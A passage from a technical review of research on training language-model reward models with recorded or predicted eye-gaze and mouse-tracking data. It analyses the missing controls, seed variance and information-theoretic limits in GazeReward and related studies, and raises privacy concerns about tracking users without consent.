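Suppose a box shows 100 words of a 300-word response at a time. A reader leaves the pointer in the middle of the box, over about the 50th word, and scrolls down as they read. By the end, the pointer is over about the 250th word, even though the reader hasn't moved the mouse. If they give up halfway, the pointer stops near the 150th word. The log therefore records how far they got and how long it took. An 80-word response fits in the box without scrolling, so the pointer can stay on the rating buttons the whole time.

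Chang and colleagues trained separate forests for short, medium and long responses and, as this explanation predicts, the forest for short responses relied much more on gaze. The gain from training language models on mouse data also rose with the length of the models' responses.

Earlier research on web search had found a similar link. *Voila-A* (2024), a paper on training image-and-text models with gaze, cites several studies in which pointer and gaze positions were highly correlated, more closely vertically than horizontally. One would expect this if people move the pointer down a page without tracing each line. Papoutsaki and colleagues cite a finding that pointer and gaze are close together when people aim at something to click, but not when the pointer is idle.

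People also differ in how they use the pointer. *An Exploration of Cursor tracking Data* (2015) lists three ways of using it while reading search results: following the eye along the lines, following it down the page, and marking a result. *Enriching Verbal Feedback from Usability Testing* (2023) notes that other people leave the pointer idle or use it only to scroll. If a response is long enough to need scrolling, the scroll position shows roughly which part is on the screen for all of these readers, but not which word they are reading. PreferRead had to blur the rest of the text to get word-level positions from the mouse.

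Page design also affects the result. Phones have no pointer, and many chatbots show a response on a page that scrolls as a whole. The software could still log the scrolling there, but Chang and colleagues did not test whether scrolling alone predicts preference as well as the pointer does.

### Cost and consent in everyday use

Unlike a reward model that works from text, the forest cannot score a new response until someone has read it, because its input is the reader's behaviour. Chang and colleagues name this as a limitation because in RLHF, people would have to read each new batch of responses before training could continue. Reading 20,000 responses at 30 seconds each would take about 167 hours. They avoided the problem by using DPO, which needed only the responses that workers had already read.

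The users of a popular chatbot already read its responses, so recording their behaviour would cost very little. But they usually see one response at a time, and behaviour was much less informative in that setting. When Chang and colleagues used the forest to predict a worker's rating of a single response from 1 to 5, it explained only about 5% of the variance, partly because workers rarely changed their rating within a session. Comparing each response with the previous one worked better, but workers preferred the newer response 70% of the time. The researchers removed enough of those cases to balance the two answers, and the 62.9% accuracy applies to the balanced set. Always guessing the newer response would have been right more often in the original data.

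Webcam gaze tracking requires more from the user than mouse tracking. The browser asks for permission to use the camera, and IFLLM's workers had to calibrate the tracker in every session and keep their heads inside a marked area. A website can log mouse movements without asking permission. Chang and colleagues had their workers' consent, stored no video and anonymised the data, but they worry that their research could encourage companies to track people's mouse or even eye movements without consent. Mouse tracking is the greater concern because it gave the more useful signal and users would be unlikely to notice it.

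SearchGazer processes video on the user's own computer, so the website receives estimated gaze positions but no images. But those positions can still reveal which passages a person read closely, for example in a response about a medical symptom or a debt. Chang and colleagues also mention a risk to competition. A company with many users would collect more feedback, which it could use to improve its model and attract more users. This might eventually leave people with fewer language models to choose from.

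## Whether the gains survive with predicted gaze

Chang and colleagues recorded the people whose preferences they wanted to predict. GazeReward instead calculated gaze measures from the prompt and response, which the reward model receives anyway, and the model still became more accurate. This is puzzling because a calculation can't add facts that its input lacks.

### What predicted gaze can add to the text

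Write T for the prompt and both responses, C for the annotator's choice and G for the gaze measures. A frozen predictor computes G from T, so anyone who knows T can work out G, and

P(C | T, G) = P(C | T)

In information-theoretic terms, the conditional mutual information I(C; G | T) is zero, which means that once the text T is known, the predicted gaze G does not change the probability of any choice C.

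Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the plain advice in response A of the invented rice-storage example to the explanation about Bacillus cereus in response B. The predictor gives "Bacillus cereus" the same long reading time for every annotator, so knowing that time doesn't change the 60% probability that a given annotator chose A. The best guess is always A, which is right 60% of the time.

Now suppose an eye tracker records the annotators. Among those who prefer A, 70% slow down sharply at "Bacillus cereus", compared with 40% of those who prefer B. By Bayes' rule,

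P(A | slowed down) = 0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 72%

P(A | did not slow down) = 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 43%

Guessing A for annotators who slowed down and B for the others is right 66% of the time. The extra six points come from how each annotator reacted to the text, which is information the text itself doesn't contain.

The argument applies to every method that computes gaze from the text alone, including the gaze-informed reward model that Galliamov and colleagues used in reinforcement learning. It would not apply to a predictor that also received earlier recordings of the annotator. Papadopoulos and colleagues make the related objection that synthetic gaze signals "do not capture actual human attention". That is true of an individual's attention, but a good predictor captures some of what readers have in common.

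However, the equation describes someone who already knows the true value of P(C | T). A reward model has to estimate it, and GazeReward was trained on only a few thousand pairs. Predicted gaze could help a reward model use information that is already in the text, just as a person with five seconds to decide whether a number is divisible by 7 would benefit from being told, even though the digits determine the answer. The gains are therefore possible, but they need an explanation other than feedback from readers.

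### Five explanations and their controls

The explanation most favourable to gaze is that the predictor adds information about how people read. It was trained on human eye movements, which the reward model was not, and its output may indicate which words people find difficult or important. Human data would then be contributing to the gains, though the data came from people reading newspapers and a novel, not from the annotators.

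Another possibility is that gaze measures are a convenient encoding of the text. The predictors' estimates of reading times depend mostly on word length and frequency. A language model can infer these from its tokens, but it may learn faster if a single number already marks the long and rare words.

The gaze input also increases the reward model's computation. The projector is tiny, but GazeConcat roughly doubles the number of input positions, and a transformer does computation at every position. GazeConcat also places the gaze values for the whole response before its first word. Llama and Mistral normally process each word without access to later ones, so these values give them a rough outline of the response in advance. Almost any numerical summary of the words could provide such an outline.

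Regularization is anything that discourages a model from memorising chance patterns in its training data. An extra, somewhat noisy input can do this, especially when there are few training pairs. Researchers may also have found better training settings for the model with gaze than for the baseline.

Each explanation predicts a different result when the gaze input is replaced.

| Source of the gain | Control | Result that would support it |
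|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about human reading | The same predictor without its training on gaze | The gain disappears |
| Convenient encoding of the text | Word length and frequency in place of gaze | The gain remains |
| Extra parameters and positions | The same constant value for every token | The gain remains |
| Regularization | Random features, drawn afresh at each training step | The gain remains |
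| Unequal tuning | An equal search for the best settings of each model | The gain disappears |

Li and Rudzicz's predictor starts from RoBERTa, which already contains a great deal of knowledge about language. An untrained predictor with all its weights randomized would lose that knowledge along with the knowledge about reading. A better control keeps RoBERTa as it was before the gaze training and adds an output layer with random weights. If this control works as well as the trained predictor, the benefit comes from RoBERTa and not from the gaze data.

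A random number that each word receives once and keeps throughout also acts as an extra label for the word, whereas a number redrawn at every step is pure noise. It is unclear from earlier experiments what effect noise would have here, because it improved one sentiment classifier that could also use gaze but worsened another that could also use brain recordings.

Shuffled gaze is the most useful control because it keeps the gaze values and changes only the text they are paired with. Shuffling the values among the words of a response preserves their average and spread but breaks the link to individual words. Exchanging whole sequences between responses of similar length keeps the patterns realistic but pairs them with the wrong text. If neither reduces the gain, the gain does not depend on which words people read slowly.

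### What GazeReward leaves out

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared every version of GazeReward with a text-only baseline and made no other kind of comparison. Neither the paper nor its appendices report a test that replaces the predicted gaze with shuffled gaze, random features, or word length and frequency, or one that uses an untrained predictor. The results therefore show that adding the gaze module helps, but not which part of the module is responsible.

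Accuracy improved with both predictors and all three sets of measures, although the predictors differ in design, training data and scale. This could mean that reading times are useful however they are estimated, or that nearly any extra input would help.

Errors in assigning gaze to tokens provide a kind of accidental control. Depending on the predictor, GazeAdd assigns the reading time of some words to a line break or inflates the reading time of long words. Accuracy rose in both cases, so exact reading times seem unimportant. But an inflated value still marks a word as long, so these results fit with GazeReward benefiting mainly from a convenient measure of word length.

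Tuning is less of a concern, because Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tuned the baseline too. They used one learning rate, 0.00005, for all experiments. It was the highest of the four they tried, so a higher one might have suited either model better. The appendix shows tuning curves only for GazeConcat, so readers can't check how close the baseline came to its best performance. The researchers also tried several dropout rates for the projector, which the baseline doesn't have. But GazeAdd improved accuracy with settings copied from GazeConcat, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain all of the gains.

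The missing controls would not have needed much computing time. Each training run took 20 to 50 hours on one graphics processor, so testing one version with shuffled gaze on three seeds would have taken 60 to 150 hours.

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, the study of questions about images, shows how much a control can change the interpretation of a result. The researchers recorded 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched crowded pictures. A large model received the fixations as suggestions and wrote solutions in which every step refers to a location in the image. Training a smaller model on these solutions raised its accuracy from 55.5% to 65.3%.

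Most of that 9.8-point gain did not require human gaze. When the large model wrote solutions without seeing any fixations, training on them raised accuracy to 64.2%, which accounts for 8.7 of the points. After further reinforcement learning, the versions with and without gaze both reached 68.8%. Gaze did improve the locations the trained model named, which were on or near the right target 84.1% of the time, compared with 79.8% without gaze. The study used recorded gaze and did not involve preferences, so it cannot show how GazeReward would perform against the same controls. It does show that other parts of a method can account for almost all of a large improvement over the original model.

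### Spreading gaze over the perceptual span

In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Chaeho Lee and colleagues at KAIST try to make predicted gaze more like human attention. GazeReward assigns reading time only to the fixated word, but English readers' perceptual span extends about 3 or 4 letter spaces to the left of the fixated letter and 14 or 15 to the right.

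Lee and colleagues therefore spread the predicted total reading time of each token over its neighbours before passing it to the projector. The share that goes from token j to token i depends on a bell curve, or Gaussian kernel, with a separate width on each side:

k(j→i) = exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²), where σ = σ_left if i < j and σ = σ_right if i ≥ j

They divide each weight by the sum of all the weights from token j, so spreading changes where the reading time goes but not the total. The new value for token i is the sum of what it receives from every token:

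g_i = Σⱼ TRTⱼ · k(j→i) / Σₘ k(j→m)

Both widths start at one token, and the reward model learns them during training along with its other parameters.

The paper illustrates this with the word "fox" in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." The predictor gives "fox" a value of 4.221, and the average learned widths in the best-performing version are 0.80 tokens to the left and 3.47 to the right. The table shows how that reading time is distributed, counting each word and the full stop as one token.

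| Token | Distance from "fox" | Weight | Reading time received |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | −3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| quick | −2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| brown | −1 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| fox | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| jumps | 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| over | 2 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| the | 3 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| lazy | 4 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| dog | 5 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| . | 6 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The weights add up to 5.09. "Jumps", for example, receives 4.221 × 0.96 / 5.09 = 0.80. Only a fifth of the reading time for "fox" stays with "fox", and almost as much goes to "jumps". With the eye on the "o" of "fox", the perceptual span ends within the second "the". More than a fifth of the time therefore goes to tokens that the reader could not yet have made out.

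Psychologists could also argue for spreading the time in the opposite direction. A correction for spillover would move some of the time on "fox" back to "brown", whereas the learned kernel moves most of it forward.

Spreading the predicted gaze values adds no information beyond the text, because the spread values are still a function of it. Spreading also blurs the differences between neighbouring words. If the blurred signal works better, the reward model probably doesn't depend much on which word a reader would find difficult.

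### Which part of the spreading helps

Lee and colleagues compared five versions on OASST1, with six seeds each. All used Llama 3 8B and placed the gaze embeddings before the text. The margins are standard deviations across seeds.

| Treatment of predicted reading times | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not spread | 69.2% ± 4.9 |
| Spread evenly over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.2% ± 1.2 |
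| Fixed bell curve, four times as wide on the right | 71.5% ± 2.3 |
| Learned bell curve, equal widths | 74.2% ± 1.9 |
| Learned bell curve, separate widths | 74.8% ± 1.3 |

The asymmetry, the feature that most clearly imitates human reading, adds only 0.6 of the 5.6 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is small compared with the variation between seeds, and that asymmetry alone cannot explain the gain.

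The fixed bell curve has a left-to-right width ratio of 1 to 4, close to the learned average of 1 to 4.3. If the actual widths are also similar (the paper's illustration of a 1 to 4 curve uses one token and four), the two kernels treat the text in nearly the same way, yet the learned one scores 3.3 points higher. The shape of human attention can hardly explain that difference. The learned widths also varied greatly between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.1 tokens on the right, while accuracy varied little. Something about adjusting the widths during training seems to help more than their final values do.

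Part of the 5.6 points may come from failed training runs in the comparison group. Lee and colleagues do not list the six results for unspread gaze, but five runs at 71.2% and one at 59.2% would give the reported average and standard deviation. In that case, the learned asymmetric curve would beat a normal run by 3.6 points. When they added the gaze embeddings to the text embeddings instead, the results for unspread gaze varied much less, and spreading the gaze added only 1.9 points with Llama 3 8B and 1.6 with the Instruct version.

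Lee and colleagues suggest that unspread gaze makes training unstable because a high value on a single token can have too much influence. Spreading evens out such values. This is plausible, but it is an argument about regularization that would apply to any noisy input, whether or not it came from a model of reading. They also tuned the learning rate for the two widths, which are parameters that unspread gaze doesn't have, and settled on a rate a thousand times as high as the one for the rest of the reward model.

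The most serious omission is a text-only baseline. Every baseline in the paper's tables, including those in the ablation study, is a version of GazeReward with unspread gaze. The abstract says only that the method beats "a baseline model", which could be misread as a model without gaze. The results therefore show that spread gaze works better than unspread gaze, but not that it works better than no gaze. If unspread gaze sometimes disrupts training, some of the reported gain could come from undoing that disruption.

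The best result here can't safely be compared with GazeReward's own text-only baseline, which scored 9.3 points lower, at 65.5%, with the same language model and dataset. Lee and colleagues removed 307 pairs with long inputs and trained on different hardware with different seeds. They closely reproduced GazeReward's score for the corresponding version with gaze, getting 69.2% compared with 69.3%. But their scores varied far more between seeds, with a margin of 4.9 points over six seeds compared with GazeReward's 0.6 over three, so GazeReward's results may be less stable than its margins indicate.

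### How closely the learned kernel matches human reading

Lee and colleagues suggest that the kernel's wider right side may link reward models to human attention. To test this, they compared the kernel with OB1-reader, a simulation of reading that spreads attention over several words at once. They set OB1-reader's attention to reach four times as far to the right as to the left, in line with the perceptual span, and calculated how closely the two rankings of positions around a fixation agree.

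The Spearman correlation was 0.46 without spreading, 0.90 with a symmetric kernel of comparable overall width, and 0.91 with the learned asymmetric kernel. So nearly all of the agreement comes from both giving less weight to more distant words. The comparison window also covers one word to the left and three to the right, which builds some asymmetry into every version.

The learned widths vary more than one would expect if they reflected how people read, since the wider side of an English reader's perceptual span does not change from one dataset to another. On OASST1, the right side was 4.3 times as wide as the left in the version used for this comparison, but only 1.25 times as wide when the same language model received gaze by addition. On HelpSteer2, the left side was wider, at 3.2 tokens against 1.9.

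Lee and colleagues suspect that HelpSteer2 gave a weaker training signal because it usually has only two responses per prompt, and the two may be similar in quality. OASST1 averages 2.8 responses and UltraFeedback has 4, so the researchers could pair the best with the worst. This may explain the smaller gain and some of the variation in the widths. It also means that the widths, unlike the perceptual span, depend on the preference data.

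### The largest gain came from an AI's preferences

The method's largest gain was on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts whose responses were rated by a language model rather than by people. The results below are for Llama 3 8B with the gaze embeddings placed before the text.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Unspread gaze | Spread gaze | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | People | 69.2% | 74.8% | 5.6 |
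| HelpSteer2 | People | 59.5% | 62.6% | 3.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 65.7% | 74.2% | 8.6 |

Lee and colleagues expected spreading to capture "aspects of human cognitive processing relevant to preference judgment". But UltraFeedback's labels come from a model rather than directly from human judgement, and that model has no eye movements, no perceptual span and no difficulty with long words. Features modelled on human gaze still helped predict the model's choices, and they helped more than they did in predicting people's choices.

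When the labels come from a language model, the argument about information applies even to recorded gaze. The model's rating depends on the text, its instructions and the random numbers used to generate its answer, and a person's eye movements cannot carry any information about those random numbers. Once the text and instructions are known, recorded gaze would therefore add nothing about how the model rated the response.

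This need not be a refutation, for two reasons. First, language models are trained on human writing and usually on human preferences, so their ratings overlap with people's, and a feature that reflected human judgement could help predict both. Second, UltraFeedback has about eight times as many examples as OASST1 and more sharply contrasting pairs, so any useful feature might show a larger effect there. Researchers would need human and AI labels for the same pairs to separate these explanations. If spreading helped equally with both, the gain would probably come from properties of the text that affect both human and AI ratings.

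Still, the result removes one argument for predicted gaze. A gain in preference accuracy alone does not show that a reward model has captured how people judge responses, because the same method can produce a larger gain on data with no human judgments.

### Recorded and predicted gaze on the same responses

OASST-ETC allows a direct comparison, because Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran Li and Rudzicz's predictor on the same responses their 24 participants had read. The table gives Cohen's d for the difference between rejected and chosen responses. Positive values mean the rejected response had the higher average per word, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

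| Measure | Recorded, all pairs | Predicted, all pairs | Recorded, 107 pairs read by three people | Predicted, same 107 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | 0.20* | 0.12* | 0.26* | 0.09 |
| First fixation duration | 0.18* | 0.22* | 0.20* | 0.19 |
| Number of fixations | 0.17* | 0.06 | 0.25* | 0.01 |

Predicted gaze shows a smaller difference in total reading time than recorded gaze, and almost none in the number of fixations. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute the weaker differences to the predictor's small training set and its lack of data from this task. First fixation duration is an exception, with a predicted difference slightly larger than the recorded one across all pairs. On the 107 pairs, the predicted difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

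A difference in predicted gaze can only come from the text, so at least some of the contrast between chosen and rejected responses can be detected without recording any readers. Some of it could be an artefact. The software that located words on the screen sometimes treated several of the predictor's words as one, and the researchers then added up their predicted values. If rejected responses contained more such words, their averages would be inflated.

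The rest of the recorded difference may come from skimming rather than from the readers' opinions. Skimming would lower the recorded reading time per word of the chosen responses, which were longer. It would not affect the predicted time, because the predictor trained mostly on single sentences and so cannot have learned to imitate skimming.

The other problem is that the labels came from OASST1's volunteers, not from the people whose gaze was recorded. One person's eye movements cannot show why a stranger chose a response years earlier, beyond what the text and the reactions of readers in general would suggest. For these labels, recorded gaze is therefore about as useful as perfectly predicted gaze. It could measure the text's difficulty better, but it would contain hardly any feedback from the person who made the choice.

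The paper also does not test whether the effects for recorded and predicted gaze differ. The fact that one is significant and the other is not doesn't show that they do. With 326 pairs, each value of d has a standard error of about 0.055, so the gap of 0.08 in total reading time would be about one standard error of the difference if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since both values come from the same texts, and a proper test would compare recorded and predicted gaze pair by pair.

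### The comparison still missing

None of the preference experiments described so far trained the same reward model once with recorded gaze and once with predicted gaze. Chang and colleagues compared text with recorded gaze and mouse movement on the same 695 pairs, but did not test predicted gaze. The closest result is that ScanTextGAN's generated scanpaths helped sentiment and sarcasm classifiers as much as recorded gaze did, but those classifiers did not predict preferences.

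In 2025, Lopez Cardona, Abadal and Arapakis proposed comparing real with synthetic gaze as a training signal for models that process both images and text, in *Improving Vision-LLMs with Human Cognitive Signals*. They planned to record people's eye movements during preference annotation and train a predictor of human attention on the recordings before making the comparison. They would then combine DPO with edits to the model's attention, partly to reduce descriptions of things that are not in the image. They do not appear to have published any results yet.

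For text, researchers could begin with OASST-ETC, which contains recorded gaze, predicted gaze and each reader's own choice. They could train three small reward models, one on the text alone, one on the text and predicted gaze, and one on the text and recorded gaze, then test them on new readers and prompts. Each model should predict the readers' choices and, separately, the original OASST1 labels. If recorded gaze carries feedback from the reader, it should improve predictions of that reader's choices more than predictions of the labels, which came from other people. There is no such reason to expect this difference with predicted gaze.

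The dataset may be slightly too small for this. Its 24 readers made about 720 choices. If recorded gaze adds 4 points of accuracy and the two models disagree on 20% of the choices, McNemar's test would detect the difference only about two times in three, even if every choice served as test data in turn. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 1,000 choices, and more if choices by the same reader resemble each other.
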